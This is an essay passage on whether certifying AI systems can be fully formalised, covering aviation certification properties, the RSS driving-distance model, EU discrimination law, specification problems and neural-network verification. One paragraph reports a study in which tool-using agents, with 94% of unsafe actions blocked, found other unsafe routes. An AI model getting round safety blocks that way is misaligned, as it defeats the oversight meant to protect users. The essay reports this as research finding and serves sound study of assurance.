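# Can the certification of AI systems be fully formalised, or does it need contextual judgement?

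## What certification decides and what it would mean to formalise it

Certification is a declaration by an authorised body or person, based on evidence, that people may use a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Flight computers, pacemakers and railway signals all go through some version of it. AI systems are a newer case, and they are harder to certify because their behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. In civil aviation, the certifying authorities are public bodies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) compares their emerging rules for machine learning, which still differ.

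Elsewhere the certifier is often an independent certification body. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes many of the standards that certifiers use but issues no certificates. A certificate may concern a product, a process, a management system or a person, according to *What is certification?* (2021) from IAF, then the international forum for accreditation. Regulation creates the need for certification in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. In other fields, firms seek it voluntarily to stand out from competitors and win customers' trust, as CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government post, describes.

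Standards bodies define certification as third-party attestation, meaning attestation by someone other than the supplier or the customer. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines attestation as the issue of a statement, based on "a decision following review", that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. The statement carries no contractual or legal guarantee. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) nonetheless calls certification a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Both descriptions can hold, because a certificate can change what its holder may do without anybody promising that nothing will go wrong. However, the definition doesn't cover whether the requirements themselves are adequate. A statement that a system fulfils them amounts to permission to use it only if fulfilling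 them is enough for acceptable use, and somebody has to have decided that it is.

A landing aid for a small aircraft can serve as an example. A camera photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network (a program made of many simple numerical units whose settings come from training) picks out the runway in each image. The aid uses the runway's position in the image to work out where the aircraft is, then shows the pilot which way to correct. The FAA's technical report *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) describes a similar system. The aid's operating conditions are the situations in which the authority certifies its use. They might follow those in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026): the runway has distinctive markings and is fully in view, the aircraft is on the approach path of only one runway,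 and it lands in clear daylight without fog.

The manufacturer starts from a specification, the written statement of what the aid must and must not do. Verification checks that the aid meets its specification, and validation checks that both meet the real need. ISO 13485, a quality standard for medical devices, makes much the same distinction. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway) summarises it as requiring manufacturers to verify design outputs against design inputs and validate them against user needs. An aid can pass verification and fail validation. If the specification asks only for the runway's position, the aid may report it accurately and still not warn the pilot on the one approach where the camera cannot detect the runway. Neither check is itself a certificate, and ISO (2020) added separate entries for "verification", "validation" and "decision" when it revised its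 standard vocabulary.

Formal verification is stricter because it requires a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a specification written in logic. For camera-guided landing, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) find that such a proof is hard to begin because engineers lack a mathematical model of how the aircraft's position determines the image the network receives.

A benchmark score is even further from a verdict. It comes from a test suite, a fixed set of inputs or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study that does not state FAA policy, gives scores for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The test suite had 26,396 simulated images, divided by time of day and weather. Performance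 was measured as a loss that combines the squared errors in sideways position and heading, so lower is better. The network trained on all conditions had a loss of about 2.7 under overcast skies, 3.2 in the morning, 3.7 in the afternoon and 15.7 at night. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether 15.7 is good enough. Somebody has to decide how large an error the aircraft can tolerate, whether it will land at night at all, and whether images of one simulated airport can stand in for real ones.

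Other work lies between an application and a certificate. The applicant may present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in the case or the step that supports it. Engineers may also look for unforeseen failures. This is open-ended inquiry, in which the questions, methods and standards of success may change as the work proceeds. Some risk remains after all the safety measures are in place, and the authority must accept this residual risk or refuse the certificate.

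### A procedure with nothing left to interpret

Suppose now that a rulebook replaces the authority's discretion. Its inputs are a system, the evidence about that system and the intended use, meaning the purpose together with the operating conditions. Its output is one of two words:

rulebook (system, evidence, intended use) → "certify" or "refuse"

Certification is formalised if explicit rules fix the verdict in every case without further interpretation. This condition is demanding because the rules must cover cases their drafters never thought of, and neither the rules nor their inputs can be left open to interpretation. Suppose the rulebook requires the landing aid to find the runway in 99.9% of a representative set of images. If no rule laid down in advance settles which sets are representative, an expert has to decide whether the images represent the relevant airports well enough, and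 that decision is a contextual judgement.

Holloway's NASA memorandum *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019) describes a thought experiment that comes close to this picture. It imagines an Earth with an oracle named Quinn, whose every answer is true. If Quinn declares a piece of landing software suitable for an aircraft, the official in charge can approve it without knowing how it was built or even which regulations apply. The official has nothing to interpret, but is relying on Quinn's word rather than on rules. Formalisation would have to produce equally final answers from rules that people can read. Without Quinn, the official needs to know that a given set of properties is sufficient for approval and that the product has all of them. Holloway assumes that his own set is sufficient and concedes that nobody has conclusively demonstrated it. He also thinks current practice can't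 establish with certainty that a product has the properties, except perhaps in cases too simple to be of practical interest.

Formalising is therefore trivial by itself. A rulebook that refuses every system fixes every verdict, and so does one that certifies only systems with names shorter than ten letters. The dispute is over whether a rulebook can fix every verdict correctly, and the standard for correctness has to come from outside the rulebook.

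People who say that certification "can be formalised" may mean that someone can write the process down, that the rules determine every verdict, or that a machine can carry out the process. Only the second claim is about formalisation in the sense just given, and one of these claims can easily be true while another is false.

A ten-page procedure for approving landing aids could list every form, meeting and signature, and require the assessor, at step seven, to confirm that the safety assessment is adequate. Although the whole process is written down, two assessors could follow it exactly and reach opposite verdicts.

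Rules can also determine every verdict even when no machine can work them all out. Suppose the rule is to certify a program if and only if it never loops forever, whatever its input. Every program either meets this condition or doesn't, so the rule needs no interpretation. But Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. In practice, an authority would use a narrower rule, perhaps certifying a program only if the applicant supplies a proof that a checking program accepts. A machine can apply that rule, but it would refuse some programs that never loop forever.

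Certification is automated when a machine carries it out, whether or not anyone can state the rules behind the verdicts. An authority could, for example, train a neural network on the files of past applications and have it print "certify" or "refuse" for the next one. The network's numerical settings are a rule in a thin sense, because they fix an output for each input. But nobody laid them down as a criterion for approving landing aids, and nobody could tell a rejected manufacturer which requirement its product had missed.

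### The three Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties are a compact statement of what the rules would have to cover. An international working group drafted them, and NASA published them in Holloway's memorandum. The group intended the three properties together to suffice for approving a product for use on an aircraft. Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues (2025) have since applied them to three machine-learning systems, one of which guides landings, in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*. The wording is as follows.

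- Intent: the defined intended behaviour must be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- Correctness: the implementation must be "correct with respect to its defined intended behavior", and must be so "under foreseeable operating conditions".
- Innocuity: this property concerns "any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior". Such a part must have "no unacceptable impact".

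The labels have no meaning beyond their definitions, as Holloway notes. Desired behaviour is the needs and constraints that the stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. Defined intended behaviour is the record of these, typically a specification. The implementation is the item, or combination of related items, for which someone seeks approval. An item is a hardware or software element with bounded and well-defined interfaces. Foreseeable operating conditions are the external and internal conditions of use, "encompassing all known normal and abnormal conditions".

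An unacceptable impact is one that compromises the safety assessment. That assessment is the systematic work of identifying and classifying failure conditions, evaluating the design against the resulting safety objectives and against common causes of failure and threats, adding intended behaviours where these evaluations show they are needed, and showing that the implementation meets the objectives. A failure condition is a condition that affects the aircraft or its occupants and results at least partly from failures or errors. The group avoided the words "requirements", "verification" and "validation" because people tend to ignore a written definition of a term they think they already understand.

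For the landing aid, Intent requires the specification to capture everything that pilots, safety engineers and regulators need. Leaving out the warning for a lost runway would be a failure of Intent, however well the aid met its specification. Restricting the aid to approaches with a single runway might be another, if the customers fly to airports with two parallel runways. To find such omissions, the assessor has to compare the specification with what Holloway describes as an intellectual understanding of what the stakeholders need. The framework lets applicants state, without justifying it, the assumption that the stakeholders know enough to express those needs.

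Under Correctness, the assessor asks whether the aid, as built, meets its specification in all foreseeable conditions, which are wider than the operating conditions on the certificate. For example, the authority may restrict use to clear daylight, but fog could foreseeably drift over the runway while the aircraft is descending. Holloway warns against dismissing conceivable conditions merely because they seem extremely improbable, but also against requiring applicants to consider everything anyone could imagine. He leaves the balance to "established practices and common sense". Experts drafted these definitions with great care and knowingly left room for contextual judgement.

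Innocuity concerns anything in the aid that its specification did not call for. For example, if the manufacturer buys image software that includes a video-recording function, it would need to check whether that function could delay the guidance in the last seconds before touchdown. In ordinary software an engineer can find the extra code and study it, but Paul and colleagues observe that one cannot always pick out parts of a neural network and trace them to requirements. For their own system, they instead ask that the safety assessment identify every potential failure condition of the network component, and that requirements on the component or on downstream equipment mitigate each one. They admit that it is hard to prove mathematically that such a list is complete.

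### Three positions

The view that rules can in principle suffice appears more often as an ambition than as an outright claim. On this view, standards require expertise because nobody has yet finished making them precise. Fisher and colleagues come close to this view. They hold that it is not possible "nowadays" to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could use to check, verify and certify a system's behaviour, and they propose a roadmap for regulators, engineers and researchers. The word "nowadays" suggests that the obstacle is present technique. But they do not claim that the obstacle will ever disappear entirely, and they set aside the question of what makes an autonomous system's decision a good one, so the view can be attributed to them only with some reservation.

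Others think that judgement cannot be eliminated. Daw and Holloway defend a version of this view for new technologies. They argue that checklists work where industry and regulators already agree on the objectives and how to meet them. Without that agreement, the applicant must also propose and justify the objectives, and the authority must assess an argument. Daw and Holloway insist that this assessment has to be manual at first. They accept that automation may help once experience has validated a means of compliance, but point out that the technology is no longer new by then. Anyone who holds that judgement can never be eliminated would have to say that mature technologies need it too.

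Rules could also cover some steps of certification, with people handling the rest. Paul and colleagues divide the work this way for their runway system. They encode its requirements in a machine-readable language so that software can help to assemble the safety argument once the evidence exists. Customers, safety engineers, AI specialists, regulators and others must still specify, audit and agree on the foreseeable operating conditions, and engineers remain responsible for ensuring that each premise of the argument holds for the product at hand. Anyone who takes this position needs to explain which steps require people and whether that will change, since what experts have to negotiate for one landing aid may be written into a standard by the time the next is developed.

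## Writing down what the system should do

One well-documented attempt to turn an open-ended need into a rule that a machine can check comes from road traffic. Tort law, which governs compensation for harm, requires drivers to exercise "reasonable care" towards others. People can follow that instruction, but a program that controls a car has to compare numbers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model that replaces the instruction with formulas. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

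### From reasonable care to a distance in metres

The model is meant to guarantee that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The paper rejects the stronger guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, and avoiding such situations would mean never leaving the car park. The chosen guarantee depends on a notion of blame. The paper acknowledges that the norms of careful driving are fluid and become clearer only as courts rule on past accidents, so it claims to formalise only one interpretation of the duty of care.

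They then broke the duty into five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not seize the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. They present these rules as common sense, but another team might have written a different list.

Even the rule about hitting from behind needed interpretation. In the obvious version, the rear car is always responsible. But if two cars are slowly climbing a hill and the front one rolls back into the other, the common-sense view is that the front car is at fault. The authors therefore assumed at first that cars never move backwards, and later wrote a separate definition for cars that approach each other. They had no formula for choosing between definitions, and compared each one with their own sense of who was at fault.

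They also had to choose a worst case. In theirs, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes some time to respond, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes at no less than a stated rate until it stops. A gap is safe if no collision follows. From this definition, the laws of motion give the smallest safe gap:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

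Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The next term is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

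Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s before it responds, then needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 62.6 metres. Changing one parameter at a time gives quite different safe distances.

| Parameters | Safe distance |
|---|---|
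| As above | 62.6 m |
| b_min = 6 instead of 4 m/s² | 40.6 m |
| ρ = 0.5 instead of 1 s | 43.2 m |
| a = 0 instead of 3 m/s² | 45.0 m |
| No limit on b_max | 87.6 m |

Given the definition, the formula gives the exact minimum gap needed to avoid a collision in the worst case. The proof depends on when the cars are closest. The rear car may brake less hard than the front one, so once their speeds match, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a machine-checked proof that cars following RSS along a lane do not collide.

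The derivation assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. With b_min = 8 and b_max = 2 and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, although the rear car gains about 4.6 metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed. Regulators would need to watch for such values, since Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors suggest a higher b_min for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than human drivers.

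### Who chooses the numbers

The laws of motion don't determine whether b_min should be 4 or 6 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe setting the parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A very high b_max covers almost anything the front car might do, but if b_max has no limit, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic can't flow normally. If cars are 4.5 metres long and keep exactly the required gap at 20 m/s, one lane carries about 1,070 cars an hour with b_min at 4 and about 1,600 with b_min at 6. The researchers want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

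Measurements of brakes and of drivers' behaviour can inform that choice, but they can't determine how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a collision. RSS is meant to permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates parts of the model in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls these notions "fundamentally social" because they refer to what a particular society accepts.

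According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), IEEE 2846, a standard the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, formalises the assumptions behind safety-related driving decisions, including the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. The plan at the drafting stage, as *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes it, was for a formal model for specified driving scenarios that would balance safety against feasibility and would not eliminate every hazard.

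The standard does not seem to give numerical bounds. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) follows the standard for four scenarios and takes them from traffic data, "within a credible and measurable rate of occurrence". This replaces a guess about the hardest braking to expect with a measured frequency. The researchers still have to decide how rare a manoeuvre must be before a careful driver may ignore it, and which roads the data should come from.

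A regulator who fixes b_min for all cars exercises judgement once, while drafting the rule. Approving a particular car then requires no further judgement about which gaps count as safe. Supporters of formalisation can therefore admit that people choose the parameters and still hold that rules settle every later case.

### Discrimination law and decisions case by case

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, describe by contrast how judges applying European Union law on indirect discrimination decide afresh in each case which groups to compare and how large a difference is too large. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A person bringing a claim must show that harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared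 with the treatment of others in a similar situation. The other side may then try to justify the rule. Suppose an authority has to certify that a program for sorting job applications complies with this law. To automate the verdict, a programmer would need to know in advance which groups to compare and what size of difference to allow.

Neither is fixed. For example, a Danish law required extra identification from car-loan applicants who were citizens of non-EU countries. The European Court of Justice rejected a claim of ethnic discrimination, partly because a person's country of birth does not by itself establish membership of an ethnic group. The Swedish Labour Court took a broader view, accepting that an employer's language requirement might indirectly discriminate against anyone who was not Swedish, though it found the requirement justified.

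The European Court mostly describes the size of the difference in phrases such as "considerably more" women than men, but it has occasionally relied on percentages. Women made up 80% of the affected group in one case where it found discrimination, and about 87% and 88% in two cases about part-time workers. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, cited a judgment where the figure was 89% and thought that 60% would probably not be enough.

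A fixed threshold of 70% would fit all of these figures. The better evidence against a fixed threshold is that the level required varies between cases. A smaller disparity can suffice if it has persisted for a long time, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted less when the people affected belonged to a minority such as the Roma. A programmer could add duration and minority status to the rule. Wachter and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the list of relevant considerations remaining open, which they say is how European law is meant to work.

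They also show that exact statistics can give conflicting results from the same facts. In their example, which uses graduate admissions data from six departments at the University of California, Berkeley, women were 46% of rejected applicants but only 32% of those admitted. A test that checks whether most rejected applicants were women finds nothing wrong, while a test that compares the two percentages finds a marked disparity. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After an adjustment for department, women make up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight difference in their favour. All three calculations are correct, so a court would have to decide whether the choice of department explains the disparity away or itself needs explaining.

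The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Wachter and colleagues propose the adjusted comparison, which they call conditional demographic disparity, as standard evidence in cases about automated decisions. Software can compute it, but they would leave the court to decide whether the disparity is illegal. They want a consistent procedure for assessing the evidence, without a fixed interpretation of it.

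Their case also depends on current European law. Legislators deliberately left out thresholds but could add them, and US law already uses a rule of thumb for illegal disparity. A statutory threshold would change the protection people have, so it would not formalise the present law, but a certifier could apply it without interpretation. One of the authors' main objections is that developers who fix thresholds in code would shift power from the courts to themselves without democratic legitimacy. That objection would largely not apply if a parliament chose the threshold.

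The courts' flexibility also doesn't show that they decide well. Wachter and colleagues report that tests contradict one another across Europe and that single courts are inconsistent over time. They warn that flexibility can become "runaway subjectivity" that lets discriminators pick the most convenient measure. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that value judgements often stay implicit in both the Court's reasoning and technical measures of fairness.

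A warning about open legal standards, such as the duty of care, does carry over to other fields. A court could find that a car had driven carelessly even though it kept the formula's 62.6 metres, perhaps because it was following a lorry with a visibly loose load. If the aim is to satisfy existing law, complying with the formula is evidence of care but doesn't guarantee the court's verdict.

### The specification problem

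RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as inputs. In an automated car, trained components have to estimate these from camera images and other sensor data, and it is much less clear how to specify those components. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) made this one of their main challenges for formal verification in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They asked what a verification tool should check in a component that distinguishes people from other objects. Nobody can write a definition of a person in pixel values to check the component against. They thought a formal specification might be impossible to write for tasks that resemble the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation.

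They proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the component. They considered it straightforward to require that a moving vehicle keep a minimum distance from any object. This requirement doesn't need a definition of a person, because it covers every object. But RSS needs four parameters to set the distance between two cars in one lane, and a requirement about "any object" leaves open whether a car should brake hard for a drifting plastic bag. A proof about the whole vehicle also has to assume something about how often its sensors miss an obstacle, so it still depends on the component's performance.

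Seshia and colleagues suggested using software to infer an inexact specification for the component itself from recorded behaviour and other materials. Such methods can reveal regularities that nobody wrote down. However, they describe what happens rather than what should happen. For example, a following distance inferred from ordinary traffic would reflect the habits of drivers who follow too closely.

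In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) trace "semantic gaps" between intended and specified behaviour to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions that would otherwise need human intuition or ethical judgement. They point out that safety certification still requires correct and complete specifications before a system begins to operate.

The problem has become more pressing with agents built on large language models, which may change files, move money or send messages to complete a task. Some requirements on these agents are easy to formalise. For example, "check the user's identity before opening any records" is a condition on the order of events, which temporal logic can express exactly. But "do nothing the customer would object to" can't be translated this way, because its meaning depends on the customer and the situation.

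*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The reviewers note that such translations are usually well formed even when they are wrong. A verification tool will accept a well-formed mistranslation and may then correctly prove that the agent satisfies the wrong specification.

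A proof or test can only compare a system with its specification, so whoever writes the specification decides what counts as safe for that check. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the required following distance depends on b_min, the minimum braking the rear car is assumed to apply. At 20 m/s, a car 41 metres behind another complies with RSS if b_min is 6 m/s² and violates it if b_min is 4 m/s². A manufacturer has an interest in choosing a value that its product already meets.

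*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about software security, where models from one family may now write a program, defend it and test it for flaws. Using different models, conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can restore independent checking for the kinds of fault they cover. These methods can't establish what the specification should require, so Ghanem says people should have authority over it.

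### Revision, partial rules and machine drafts

Defenders of formal specification can reply that engineers don't need to get a specification right the first time. The RSS paper revises its own definitions to handle awkward cases, such as a stationary car that suddenly reverses into a parking space and hits the car behind. An explicit rule also makes failures easier to diagnose than a standard such as "reasonable care" does. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² and the cars collide, investigators can see that it exceeded the assumed maximum of 8 m/s².

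They still can't tell from the diagnosis what to change. The regulator who chose 8 knew that some drivers would occasionally brake harder, and may have accepted that collisions like this one would follow. Raising the limit would make every automated car keep a longer gap. Learning from failures also requires failures to happen, although an authority can limit the harm by certifying in stages and permitting wider use only as evidence accumulates.

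Another reply is that a specification can be useful without being complete. A rule that forbids an agent to open records before it has checked the user's identity doesn't require a full definition of safety. A certifier can refuse a system that breaks such a rule without deciding anything else about the system. Dantas and colleagues report that, in one study of household agents, monitoring during operation reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%.

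But compliance with a partial rule is not enough to justify a certificate. In a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single study, and they give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. Regardless of these figures, a list of forbidden actions is enough to refuse a certificate to any system that commits one, but granting a certificate also requires deciding that the list omits nothing important.

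The newest reply is that language models can write the candidate specifications. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 89 published algorithms from three families of techniques for running language models more efficiently. For each family, a language model proposed a formal statement of the problem that all its algorithms solve. Agents then wrote out each algorithm's assumptions and a proof that it solves the problem, which counted only if the proof checker Lean accepted it. This exposed assumptions that the original papers had mentioned in a single sentence or left in their code. It also established that eight published methods for faster text generation preserve the original model's output exactly. The original papers had claimed this without proof for five of them.

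That is far better than one would expect from the translation benchmark, but the task was also easier. "Produce the same distribution of outputs as the original model" is already a mathematical requirement, so the model did not have to interpret a social norm. The researchers kept a proposed problem statement if they could formalise a random sample of the algorithms on it, which tests whether the statement is workable. For a rule about careful driving, reviewers would also need to ask whether the statement is the right requirement.

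In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) would use foundation models only as assistants in writing specifications for vehicles, drones and other physical systems. They expect the models to extract requirements from documents, propose formal definitions and point out missing assumptions. They would check every draft for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability (whether anything could meet all the requirements at once), traceability to the system's requirements, and agreement with observed behaviour.

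Suppose a model drafts the following-distance rule with b_min, the minimum braking the rule assumes, set at 6 m/s². The syntax is correct, every term is in metres, cars can satisfy the rule, and each part traces back to the requirement to keep a safe distance. A test car that brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry track behaves as the rule assumes. A draft with b_min at 4 passes the same checks. Reviewers have to decide whether worn brakes and wet roads make 6 too optimistic, and whether the lower risk with 4 justifies the loss of road capacity. They also have to decide who has the authority to choose, since the choice affects people who will never buy the car.

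Regulators could write their answers into the rule and apply them to every later model. Finding what the draft has left out is harder to turn into a rule. Holloway's Intent property requires a reviewer to compare the draft with what drivers, pedestrians and others need. The reviewer must notice, for instance, that it does not cover the lorry with the loose load. A second model will often suggest such omissions, but if it was trained on much the same material as the first, it may overlook the same ones. Checking the draft against itself will not reveal them either.

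## What a mathematical proof about a system establishes

Suppose the authority has accepted a specification, and the manufacturer offers a mathematical proof that its system meets it. The proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those no tester would think to try, whereas testing shows only how the system behaves on the inputs tested.

For a neural network, the claim to be proved is that the output f(x) has a property P for every input x in a set X, where f is the network treated as a mathematical function. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof of this claim or for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks P. It may run out of time and return neither.

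### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the specification requires y to be at most 0.3.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. The differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 each lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so the ReLU of each lies between 0 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic ignores the connection between these two terms and adds their upper limits, which gives y ≤ 0.4. This bound is too weak to prove the property. It doesn't refute the property either, because no permitted input produces 0.4. That would require x1 to exceed x2 by 0.2 while x2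 exceeded x1 by 0.2.

Splitting the problem into cases restores the connection. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second term is zero and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 0.2. If x1 is smaller, the first term is zero and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 0.2. Every permitted input falls under one of these cases, so y never exceeds 0.2 and the property holds. If the specification had required y ≤ 0.1, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4.

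The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Each ReLU unit can be in either of two states, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier can skip the split wherever the bounds already show which state a unit is in. If x1 lay between 0.55 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.45, then x1 − x2 could not be negative, and the verifier could prove y ≤ 0.2 with interval arithmetic alone. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the size of the input set as well as the size of the network.

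### What verifiers handle

The best-known early demonstration is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which examined 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units and used another aircraft's distance, direction and speed to score five pieces of advice: no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The Reluplex algorithm proved some of the required properties, ran out of time on others, and found counterexamples to a few. One property required the score for "no action" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. This is a property of the network's scores, but whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on the sensors, how the aircraft respond, and what the other pilot does.

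Later tools can handle much larger networks. The benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though only for very small changes to the image. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

The properties have grown less than the networks. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, find that most research still concentrates on local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if its answer stays the same for every input within a distance ε of x:

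for all x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

For the landing aid, x could be one photograph of a runway and ε the largest permitted change in the brightness of any pixel. Nobody has to define a runway in pixel values, which avoids the difficulty Seshia and colleagues raised about people. But the property is weak because it concerns only one photograph at a time, and a network that gave the same answer to every photograph would satisfy it while being useless. It also doesn't cover rain on the lens or a slightly tilted camera if these change the pixels by more than ε, and they may change them by far more.

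VNN-COMP states its problems in a standard language that allows only linear limits on the inputs and outputs of a single network. A manufacturer that retrains a network might want to prove that, on every permitted input, the new output differs from the old by at most 0.125. The standard language can't express that property because it involves two networks. Alberti and colleagues built CAISAR to accept such statements. It combines both networks and the subtraction into one larger network, which existing verifiers can process. Verifiers can therefore check more properties, but somebody still has to decide that a difference of 0.125 is harmless.

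They also describe an "embedding gap" between the program that engineers specified and the one that the verifier checked. Software usually rescales an image before the network receives it, and the verifier may not account for that step. If the software divides brightness by 0.25, a limit of 0.01 on changes to the network's input allows a change of only 0.0025 in the original image. An engineer who overlooked the rescaling would believe the proof covered changes four times as large as it does.

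Rounding causes another mismatch. Most verifiers model a network in exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network computes with rounded numbers. In the single-precision format that many networks use, 0.6 − 0.4 comes out at about 0.20000002, because the computer stores both numbers only approximately. This is harmless if y may be as large as 0.3. If the limit were exactly 0.2, the program would exceed it even though the proof was correct for the formula. Engineers can fix both mismatches with explicit rules that require the specification to include the rescaling and the proven bound to leave a margin for rounding.

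### Four necessary rules for earthquake damage

Verifiers can establish more informative properties where experts can state them in terms of the model's inputs. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, did this for models that predict whether an earthquake will make liquefied ground slide sideways. The models learned from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. They had four inputs: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face (such as a riverbank), the slope, and the strength of the shaking. Kumar wrote four rules:

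- If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model must not predict spreading.
- Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- More than 2.5 kilometres from a free face, with shaking below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
- The previous rule must hold at least where the ground is almost flat.

The last rule follows from the third. Kumar included it to test whether a model that broke the third rule also broke it in the clearest cases.

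To check a rule, a solver searches for an input that breaks it, such as a site with groundwater at 5.2 metres where the model predicts spreading. The solver either finds such a site or proves that none exists. The search always finishes because the models consist of decision trees. Each branch compares one input with a fixed number, so the trees divide the possible sites into finitely many boxes, and the prediction is constant within each box.

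| Model | Accuracy | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | None |
| Boosted trees, constrained during training | 69.3% | Shaking only |
| Explainable boosting machine, unconstrained | 80.1% | None |
| Explainable boosting machine, all inputs constrained | 67.2% | All but groundwater |

Tests would probably have missed some of these violations. Only four of the 7,291 sites fall under the third rule and only one under the fourth, so a model could make absurd predictions at those sites with almost no effect on its accuracy. None of the 33 variants that Kumar compared both exceeded 80% accuracy and satisfied every rule.

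Kumar calls the rules necessary conditions and points out that satisfying them does not guarantee correctness in all respects. For example, a model that always predicts "no spreading" satisfies all four rules. It would be right at 58% of the Christchurch sites but would miss every site where the ground moved. Like a list of forbidden actions, the rules can justify refusing a certificate but not granting one. The thresholds came from local observations, and Kumar advises engineers elsewhere to recalibrate them.

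### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proofs would establish more if they covered the consequences of an AI system's actions as well as its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for such proofs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome.

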